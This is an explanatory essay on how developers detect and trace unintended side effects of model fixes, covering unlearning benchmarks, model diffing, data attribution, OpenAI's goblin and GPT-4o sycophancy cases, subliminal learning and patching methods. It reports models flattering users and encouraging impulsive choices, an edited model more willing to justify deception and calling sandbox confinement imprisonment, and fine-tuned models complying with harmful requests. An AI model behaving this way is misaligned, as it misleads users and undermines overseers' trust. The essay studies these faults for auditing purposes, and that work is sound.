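A developer who makes a model unlearn anthrax will want to know whether it still understands flu, vaccines and basic immunology. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a test to measure how far the damage from unlearning extends. They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions about knowledge useful for biological weapons, and had a language model reduce these to 584 topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. The language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions about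 each article. Many articles appear on several lists, so the test has only 352,961 different questions.

An article's distance from a topic is either its position in the list or a similarity score calculated from the text. For the influenza B virus, the first ten articles include one on influenza A. Rhinovirus comes between positions 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Articles after position 500 are unrelated, such as one on database software. When paid volunteers compared a very close article with a distant one, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time. When both articles were distant, they agreed no more often than chance, so the scale is reliable only for broad bands.

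Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the model after unlearning, and $U$ a model's accuracy on questions about topic $c'$. The ripple effect at distance $x$ from the target $c$ is the average loss of accuracy there:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c') \;\big|\; d(c, c') = x\,\big]$$

Plotting $R$ against $x$ gives a curve instead of a single score. Rinberg and colleagues plotted these curves for eight unlearning methods applied to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Every method did the most damage near the target, but their effects further away differed greatly. With ELM, which trains the model to answer as if it had never learned the subject, accuracy rose smoothly with distance from the target. TAR, designed to stop anyone training the knowledge back in, caused steep losses at all distances. So did GradDiff, which raises the model's error on unwanted texts while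 keeping it low on others. Two further methods left accuracy on distant topics almost unchanged.

The models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest neighbouring topics. An unlearning method can therefore suppress answers to the exact test questions while leaving much of the dangerous subject intact and damaging harmless knowledge of more distant topics.

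The researchers repeated the test of ELM on Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models and got nearly the same curve as on Llama. They compared a second method, RMU, only on Llama and Zephyr, and the results again matched closely. The method seems to determine the shape of the curve, because the curve changed when they switched methods within one model but stayed similar when they used the same method on different models. This evidence is weaker than results from four separate model families would be, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. All the models also learned from similar text, so they could organise biological knowledge in similar ways, which could contribute to the similarity between the curves.

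### Why a general benchmark missed the damage

Earlier evaluations of the same eight methods used MMLU, a general test of academic subjects, and reported very small losses. An average over many subjects dilutes local damage. If 2 per cent of a test's questions are close to the unlearned topic and accuracy on them falls by 30 points, the overall score falls by only 0.6 points. Testing on random facts hid the side effects of weight edits in the same way. The same happened with behaviour in Kaplan's preliminary run over seven kinds of misalignment, where two kinds shifted clearly but the overall score did not move.

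Dilution can't explain why MMLU also missed the losses that TAR and GradDiff caused far from the target. Part of the reason may be that RippleBench counts each question at nearly eight different distances on average. The methods target dangerous biology as a whole, but the benchmark measures distance from one of the 584 topics at a time. An article far from anthrax may be close to smallpox, so some of the damage at the far end of a curve is probably nearby damage counted again. Counting each question once, at its distance from the nearest target, would avoid this.

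### Finding changes without knowing where to look

RippleBench measures distance by topic, so it would not have led anyone who trained a model on insecure code to check whether the model praised dictators. To find changes like that, a developer needs prompts chosen without the fix in mind.

Prompts for comparing models can come from real conversations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model described how the answers differed, and the researchers checked the descriptions on 500 other prompts. They found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

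Ordinary prompts reveal rare changes less reliably. When Kempf and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description "gives harmful advice" applied to only 3.4 per cent of the held-out comparisons. At that rate, a developer who read 20 answers would have an even chance of seeing no harmful advice. The method failed completely on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to show that assumption.

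A developer can also test the model with prompts about values and character, though some reveal much more than others. When Pope and colleagues planted personas in a model, prompts about wanting a large following exposed 95 per cent of the other personas, while prompts about conservative politics exposed 41 per cent. The tests can also include behaviours whose gradients or activations overlap with those of the fix, and prompts that imitate the training data.

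A developer with access to a model's token probabilities or internal features can look for changes before they appear in its answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, which can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal features to find tendencies that existing tests do not cover. The developer would still have to check whether these differences affect the model's answers.

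### Testing descriptions blind

A language model asked to describe the difference between two sets of answers will usually describe one, even if the sets differ only by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore test each description on answers that the describing model was not given. They group prompts by subject and have both models write a short free-form answer to each prompt. One language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis about how they differ, such as that the second model is more clinical in tone. Another language model then receives the hypothesis and a single new answer, with no label showing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of each model.

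The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model gets a higher score than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Planted personas were easy to find. In every run, at least one group of prompts about a different persona led to a hypothesis that identified the planted one, and the hypotheses that passed the test had an average AUC of 0.94. But while a wish to influence the world was found with 88 per cent of the other groups, opposition to LGBTQ rights was found with only 10 per cent, probably because the model tended not to express it. The side effects of most targeted fixes are probably weaker than a planted persona and harder to find.

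They then examined a Llama 3 model after ten factual edits with ROME. Its answers to yes-or-no questions about 135 traits and opinions barely changed, with the probability of agreeing moving by about 1.5 percentage points on average. But an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses drawn from free-form answers to the same material passed the blind test. The edited model tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales, and it was more willing to justify deception. It also described confinement to a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as imprisonment. Its yes-or-no answers on that subject had moved by only 1.1 points, so a model can keep agreeing with the same statements while giving quite different reasons.

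These differences were real but mostly slight, with an average AUC of 0.63. The number found also depended on the judge. Across three sets of prompts, an average of 29 hypotheses passed with the original judge and 14 with another. Pope and colleagues did not run a control edit, so it is unclear whether the greater tolerance of deception came from the particular facts or from editing the model at all.

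A third case shows how much the prompts matter. An earlier project tried to make a Llama 2 model forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses passed when the prompts were about values, but about 10 out of 50 passed when the prompts were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Those hypotheses described an unlearned model that left blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors, but none mentioned Harry Potter.

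### Ten false alarms in 200 tests

Pope and colleagues' three sets of prompts produce 200 hypotheses for each fix. Suppose a developer tests 200 behaviours at the 5 per cent level after a fix that changed nothing. The expected number of false alarms is

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10$$

If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false alarms is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000. A developer who reported the ten most striking differences would have a convincing list of side effects that do not exist.

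False alarms are still a problem when some changes are real. If 20 of the 200 behaviours changed and the tests detect 80 per cent of them, the developer finds 16 real changes and 180 × 0.05 = 9 false alarms, so more than a third of the findings are wrong.

Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. The developer sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

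$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false alarms they will accept. That result and all those before it count as findings. With 200 tests and $q$ = 0.05, the limit is 0.00025 for the smallest p-value and 0.004 for the sixteenth.

The stricter limit makes slight changes harder to detect, but scoring more answers helps. Pope and colleagues estimate that a single real change among 135 hypotheses needs an AUC of about 0.72 to pass if the judge scores 80 answers, but only 0.60 if it scores 400. Researchers can also repeat the promising tests on fresh prompts. In the example with 25 findings, a second round at the 5 per cent level would keep about 13 of the 16 real changes and, on average, fewer than one of the 9 false alarms.

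### What each method costs and misses

The two approaches are good at different things. RippleBench can locate a loss of knowledge precisely, because it has a correct answer for every question and thousands of questions at each distance. It needs no judge, and a developer can reuse the questions for every fix with the same target. The full set requires each model to answer more than 350,000 questions, so a sample from each distance band would be more practical for frequent checks. Because RippleBench is multiple-choice, it can't detect a change in tone, honesty or values, and it covers only the chosen topic and those near it.

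Pope and colleagues' method can find changes that nobody specified in advance. Writing and testing 200 hypotheses costs about $0.09 each in fees, plus the cost of generating tens of thousands of answers. The method finds typical differences and may miss rare failures, and it can detect a change only if the prompts bring it out. Its hypotheses often combine several differences, so a developer who wants to measure one of them, such as how often the model now excuses deception, has to write a separate test.

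It makes sense to start with graded questions when a fix is meant to remove knowledge, and with free-form comparison when it is meant to change tone or conduct. But a fix to knowledge can also change tone or conduct, and vice versa, as the Harry Potter and ROME cases show, so a careful developer would use both methods.

### Asking the model what changed

Asking the fine-tuned model itself would take less work. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) explains how to train a low-rank adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The researchers first implanted known behaviours in a set of models, so they could train the adapter on correct descriptions. Side effects are harder because nobody knows the correct description in advance.

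Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues obtained the descriptions by measurement in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for various purposes. They gave these models and the two original models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and recorded whether each fine-tuned model had become safer or riskier. They then trained an adapter to report the result when asked. Their version receives the original layer's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs, so that it can tell the two apart.

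The table shows how often the answer "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" was correct for models that the researchers had kept out of the training.

| Test | Model with no adapter (%) | Always the commonest answer (%) | Classifier reading the activations (%) | Model with the new adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, familiar categories | 12.9 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | 29.4 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 60.6 |
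| Qwen3 14B, new categories | 22.3 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new categories | 31.8 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 51.9 |

Without the adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. So a developer learns nothing useful by asking a fine-tuned model whether it has become less safe. The adapter helped, but in new categories it beat always giving the most common answer by 8 points on Qwen and by less than 1 on Gemma. On a score that weights the three possible answers equally, the Gemma adapter did worse than random guessing in new categories.

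Training the adapter also required running the full set of safety tests on all the training models, so it saves testing only when a developer has many more fine-tuned versions to check. Even then, the developer has to know which category to ask about. At this accuracy, the reports could help the developer decide which models to test first, but a report of "unchanged" would not justify skipping the tests.

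## Step 2: Find the source in the training data and rewards

Once a developer knows which behaviour changed, the next step is to find the data or reward that changed it. There may be dozens of possible causes, because a released model has usually gone through several rounds of training with many datasets and rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one of the most detailed public accounts of such a search, is about a mostly harmless fault in which the company's models kept bringing up goblins.

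### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. Staff began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for both. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. These figures showed roughly when the habit started, but not why. The model might have changed, or people might have been talking about goblins more.

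The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most of the mentions came from Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality at the time, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. A general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly, so this was evidence against that explanation.

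Two other explanations remained. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often, and a prompt that asks for playful language may produce goblins even if training did not encourage them. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. Differences in what users ask cannot explain this gap, because the outputs answered the same task. The prompt may have produced the first goblins, but a reward that scores them higher would make them more frequent as training continued.

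The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also increased in answers without it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each, which ruled out a habit that depended on the prompt. For example, if "goblin" goes from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 3 in 100, and from 1 in 10,000 other answers to 3 in 10,000, the log-probability of the word rises by about the same amount in both. Gradient overlap predicts this result if training on a Nerdy answer affects other answers almost as strongly as it affects Nerdy ones.

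A third factor could still have raised both rates. The direct test would be to train a second copy of the model without the reward, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

### Why retiring the personality did not cure GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Going by the earlier figures, this should have removed about two-thirds of goblin mentions, and mentions in GPT-5.4 did fall. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

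The habit was easiest to see in that personality, but it also appeared elsewhere. The reward had already changed the models' weights, and developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

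OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. As a stopgap for GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to the Codex prompt that bans talk of these creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, if a later model doesn't mention goblins, that won't show how much each change contributed.

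### Sycophancy from a combination of changes

A year earlier, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. This fault seems to have had several sources. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. Staff changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

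OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A fuller report on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

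Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.5 points less than a frank one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer 0.2 points more. With only one of the changes, the flattering answer still scores 0.3 points lower. With all three, it scores 0.1 points higher, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common. Removing any one change fixes the fault, because the flattering answer then scores 0.1 points lower. An engineer who tried removing only one would think they had found the cause, but removing either of the others would have worked just as well.

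The tests missed the problem partly because no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

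The sycophantic tendency probably predates the new reward. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the assistant's first answer, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark. Most models already yielded to disagreement before post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw model into an assistant. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of disagreement rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of late pre-training, when instruction-style data entered the mix. Post-training typically changed the average effect by about 0.11, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

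Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave way on, since models built from the same base but trained differently afterwards gave way on different ones. One stage of training can therefore produce a tendency while another determines which questions it appears on. A developer investigating an update should start with what differs between the two versions, because that list is much shorter than a list of everything that ever encouraged agreement.

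### Tracing an answer back to a dataset

OpenAI compared outputs with and without the symptom and looked for a reward that scored them differently. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to training data. Its tool, TURF, uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a faulty answer, TURF finds the 1,000 training responses whose descriptions best match the fault. It then counts the features their prompts share and checks which of these also appear in the prompt that produced the faulty answer.

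Tülu 3, a model whose developers published its training data, sometimes writes computer code when a prompt merely uses formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from one coding dataset. The model seems to have learned that elaborate vocabulary signals a request for code. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that Anthropic similarly traced some of Claude's false statements to datasets of fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

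A shared feature is still only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained the model on altered data. Tülu 3 had denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date of the invention. They suspected about 250 training examples that correct false premises in the same format, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Removing these examples reduced the fault, and so did adding questions with true premises. Removing the rest of the dataset they came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, also made it less likely to contradict true statements. Testing the two groups separately showed that both the narrow set of examples and the broader dataset contributed to the fault.

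### Influence functions

Retraining without each example in turn would measure its effect directly, but a million examples would need a million training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula. Let the weights $\theta$ minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, and give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the gradient of the total loss is again zero, and differentiating this condition gives

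$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how strongly the data as a whole resist a change in each weight. If $f$ measures the behaviour, for example as the log-probability of a flattering answer, the influence of $z$ is

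$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I_f(z)/N$.

If $H$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to gradient overlap. Suppose $\nabla f$ is (1, 1), example A pushes the weights along (2, 0), and example B pushes them along (0, 1). The overlaps are 2 and 1, so A seems more important. If $H$ is instead diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the influences are 0.5 and 1, so B is more important. The training loss curves more steeply along the first weight, so A's larger push moves that weight less than B's push moves the second.

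For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The simplest method ignores $H$, while K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate it layer by layer with much smaller matrices. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which language model training rarely does.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on small models trained with and without sentences that had a known property. They kept the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether the ten most influential sentences had the property. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of them did. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30 per cent, although a plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. When the model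 had learned a fact from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may well help the model, but a developer looking for the origin of a false claim could easily misread them.

### Projecting the data onto a trait

A cheaper method is available if the behaviour has a direction $v$ in the model's activations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace $f$ in the influence formula with the activation's projection onto $v$. They then simplify by ignoring $H$ and ignoring how a change in the weights carries over from one input to another. The result measures whether learning the example would move the activations along $v$. This is approximately

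$$s(z) = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

where $a$ is the activation, $y$ the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ the answer the model would have given anyway. An even cheaper version drops the second term. Suppose the training answer projects to 0.9 in one example and the model's own answer to 0.8, while in another example they project to 0.5 and −0.2. The cheapest version ranks the first example higher, but the full score is only 0.1 for that example and 0.7 for the second, which has more to teach the model.

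For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the work on $H$. The projection took 142 seconds, and its fastest version took 57. Both did well when the training data were close in subject to the trait. When the data were maths solutions with mistakes and the trait was "evil", the fastest version sometimes found none of the harmful examples.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports one of the best results so far, on a side effect that nobody had introduced on purpose. After training on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between compliant answers and refusals, then ranked the training pairs by their similarity to this direction. In many of the top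 pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut them by 78 per cent. The simplest ablation cut harmful answers the most, by 84 per cent. It left out the data from the worst four of the twenty language models that had written the training answers, which required a good record of where the data came from.

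### What the searches cost

The table gives reported costs for ranking the data. Testing a ranking costs extra, because it requires retraining.

| Method | Amount of data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a trait direction (Goodfire) | 378,000 answer pairs | About $30, once the direction is known |
| Gradient similarity (Goodfire) | 378,000 answer pairs | About $320 |
| Language model reads every pair (Goodfire) | 378,000 answer pairs | $500 |
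| EK-FAC influence functions (Rosser and Lee) | 25,000 examples | About 16 GPU-hours |

The last row comes from Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Their 25,000 examples were a 1 per cent sample of a public fine-tuning set, so the full set would take roughly 1,600 GPU-hours if the time grew in proportion. Retraining usually takes more compute, since it requires at least one run for each source a developer wants to remove. Runs also differ by chance. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues retrained 12 times for every set of examples they removed.

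Rosser and Lee also compared the methods on a source they had planted in the training data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Method | Risky examples found (%) | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7 |
| Random removal | 50.3 | 13.9 |
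| EK-FAC | 70.8 | 12.2 |
| Change in activations | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Projection onto a trait direction | 76.4 | 2.7 |
| Language model judge | 97.3 | 0.0 |

A language model that read the examples did best, as expected when the bad advice is obvious to a reader. EK-FAC used the most GPU time but did barely better than removing examples at random. The number of bad examples a method found also did not reliably predict how much it reduced misalignment. EK-FAC found more of them than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less.

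### Behaviours with no removable source

When Rosser and Lee applied the same methods to ordinary fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 7B, most of the methods no longer worked. They tested seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that ranked highest was generally no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing a well-chosen 10 per cent did not make the model say it less. Removing every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

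The exception was refusal, which did respond to filtering. Goodfire's success also concerned refusals, so it may not extend to other side effects.

All seven habits except refusal also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, though some were weaker. They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any chat-style training brings out. If so, no small group of examples is responsible. The researchers used a shortened version of the training with a low-rank adapter, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

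Even a dataset that plainly causes a fault may contain no essential examples. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced this to 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55, so the ranking was informative. But a random 5 per cent of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to produce the full effect, and removing the top fifth still left 16 times that many. Deleting any one example would therefore change almost nothing. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a ranking calculated on a small model may not suit a larger one.

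A ranking of training examples may still be useful if deleting the top-ranked ones fails to change the behaviour. Luo and colleagues studied how readily four models admit that a question has no known answer. Deleting the 2.5 per cent of examples ranked most influential, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses in those examples moved the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting responses in random examples. The top-ranked examples are therefore good places to intervene, but this doesn't show that their original responses caused the behaviour, because the rewritten responses teach the model something new.

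In principle, developers can divide the responsibility among interacting sources by calculating each one's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every combination of the others. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that such methods generally require repeated retraining, which is infeasible even for models of moderate size. Four sources have 16 combinations, and the 20 models that supplied OLMo 2's answers have more than a million. A practical compromise is to group the data by origin, remove the most suspicious groups one at a time, and then remove them in pairs.

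### Feedback through reused outputs

Reused outputs make the search harder because the original source may be gone by the time anyone looks. Let $x_n$ be the strength of a habit in generation $n$ of a model. Suppose a reward adds $r$ in each generation, and reused outputs carry over a share $c$ of the previous generation's habit:

$$x_{n+1} = c\,x_n + r$$

With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the habit's strength in the first three generations is 1, 1.8 and 2.44. If the developer then removes the reward, the fourth generation still has a strength of 0.8 × 2.44 = 1.95, nearly twice that of the first, even though a developer auditing its rewards would find nothing wrong. If the developer instead removed the reused outputs and kept the reward, the strength would be 1 in every later generation, so eliminating the habit requires both changes.

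If $c$ were above 1, the habit would keep growing without any reward. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested seven traits by repeatedly fine-tuning a model on the previous round's outputs, starting from the same base model each time. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing deteriorated. A habit like the goblins may therefore need a continuing reward to keep growing, though it can persist for several generations without one.

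Filtering the reused outputs for creature words removes the obvious examples, but models can pass on traits through text that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a model instructed to prefer a certain animal generated training data for eight kinds of task. Copies of the same model picked up the preference from the data for all eight.

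*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. The evidence so far comes mainly from models with the same starting weights, and results for transfer between different models are mixed. A company that trains each new version on the last one's outputs may therefore often be at greater risk. The paper suggests recording which model generated each piece of data and testing that model directly. In the goblin case, this would mean checking every example written by a model trained with the Nerdy reward, including examples that don't mention goblins.

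## Step 3: Test which internal path carries the effect

A developer who has traced a side effect to certain training examples still doesn't know how those examples changed the model's answers on other topics. Training on bad medical advice, for example, might strengthen a general representation of a reckless speaker, or it might cause many small changes. Blocking one direction in the activations would help only in the first case.

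The tools, from weakest to strongest, are activation comparisons, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and path patching. The first two show what changed inside the model when its behaviour changed. With the two patching methods, the researcher changes something inside the model and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

### Comparing activations before and after

The simplest comparison is to run the original and fixed models on the same text and take the difference between their average activations. This gives a single vector that mixes everything the training changed, including subject matter and format.

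A sparse autoencoder helps separate the mixture. This small network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents, then compare its average strength in the two models.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of this research by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), points out that sparse autoencoders provide only correlational evidence. The training that changed a behaviour may also have strengthened a feature that played no part in the change. A suitable baseline removes some of these coincidences. For example, Vetter and colleagues set up their comparison so that shifts due only to the subject of the training data cancel out.

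### A patching test, step by step

Activation patching replaces one activation while the model is running and measures what happens to the output. Let $m$ be a number that measures the behaviour, $v$ the activation's natural value and $v'$ its replacement. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as

$$\text{IE} = m(v) - m\big(\text{do}(v')\big)$$

where "do" means that the researcher has set the value. To apply this to a side effect, a developer could proceed as follows:

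1. Choose a prompt on which the two models differ and a number that captures the difference, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one.
2. Run the original model and save its activation at one place, such as the output of one MLP at one token.
3. Run the fixed model on the same prompt, put the saved activation in the same place, and let the later layers recompute.
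4. Compare the number with and without the replacement.
5. Repeat the test on other prompts, then reverse it by putting the fixed model's activation into the original.

Suppose the number is −4 in the original model, 2 in the fixed model and −1 after the replacement. The indirect effect is 3, half of the total difference of 6, so about half of the side effect on this prompt passes through that place. The test doesn't show whether the change began there or came from an earlier layer. The shares for different places don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because one place may feed another.

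A developer can narrow the search by first replacing the whole residual stream at every token after a given layer. If this removes the side effect, the changed weights in later layers can't produce it on their own.

Mueller and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros, noise or activations from another prompt can each pick out different components. Causal tracing uses noise. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle, assigning "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject's tokens reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the clean activations in one part of the network and measure how much of the probability returns. They usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so the test locates a fact only roughly.

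### Separating one path from the others

Patching a component changes everything it sends to later layers, so it can't show which connection matters. Path patching can. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

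The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Path patching changes only some of these copies.

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = 3a$, and take an input of 1 and a replacement input of 0. The normal output is 12. Replacing the whole output of $f_0$ with its value at 0 gives 4, a drop of 8. Changing only the copy of $x$ that passes through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ gives 6, a drop of 6. The other 2 units of the first drop come from the path that goes straight from $f_0$ to the output.

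Researchers can also use the method to test an explanation. They keep the original input on the paths that the explanation calls important, put the replacement on all the others, and measure how far the output moves. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{change with the other paths replaced}}{\text{change with every path replaced}}$$

In the example, an explanation that left out the path through both layers would score 1 − 6/12, or 50 per cent.

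Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of how models continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, GPT-2 predicts "athan". In this explanation, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses the marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. The simplest version scored 28.2 per cent in a two-layer model. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6 per cent. A path can therefore contribute to an effect but carry less than half of it.

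Large models have too many paths to test them all. A signal can pass through or skip the attention component and the MLP in each layer, so a 48-layer model has $2^{96}$ paths (about 8 × 10²⁸), even without counting those between tokens. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searches backwards from the output and drops any partial path with little effect. On GPT-2 small, it found 97.5 per cent of the components in an earlier hand-made analysis, but only 47.6 per cent of the connections. It did much worse on the larger Qwen 2.5, probably because the search covered too few paths. For now, path patching is more practical for testing a few suspected paths than for finding which paths matter.

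### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for the internal path behind emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice or insecure code, compared feature activations before and after on 44 prompts about other subjects, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.

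To test these features, the researchers added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

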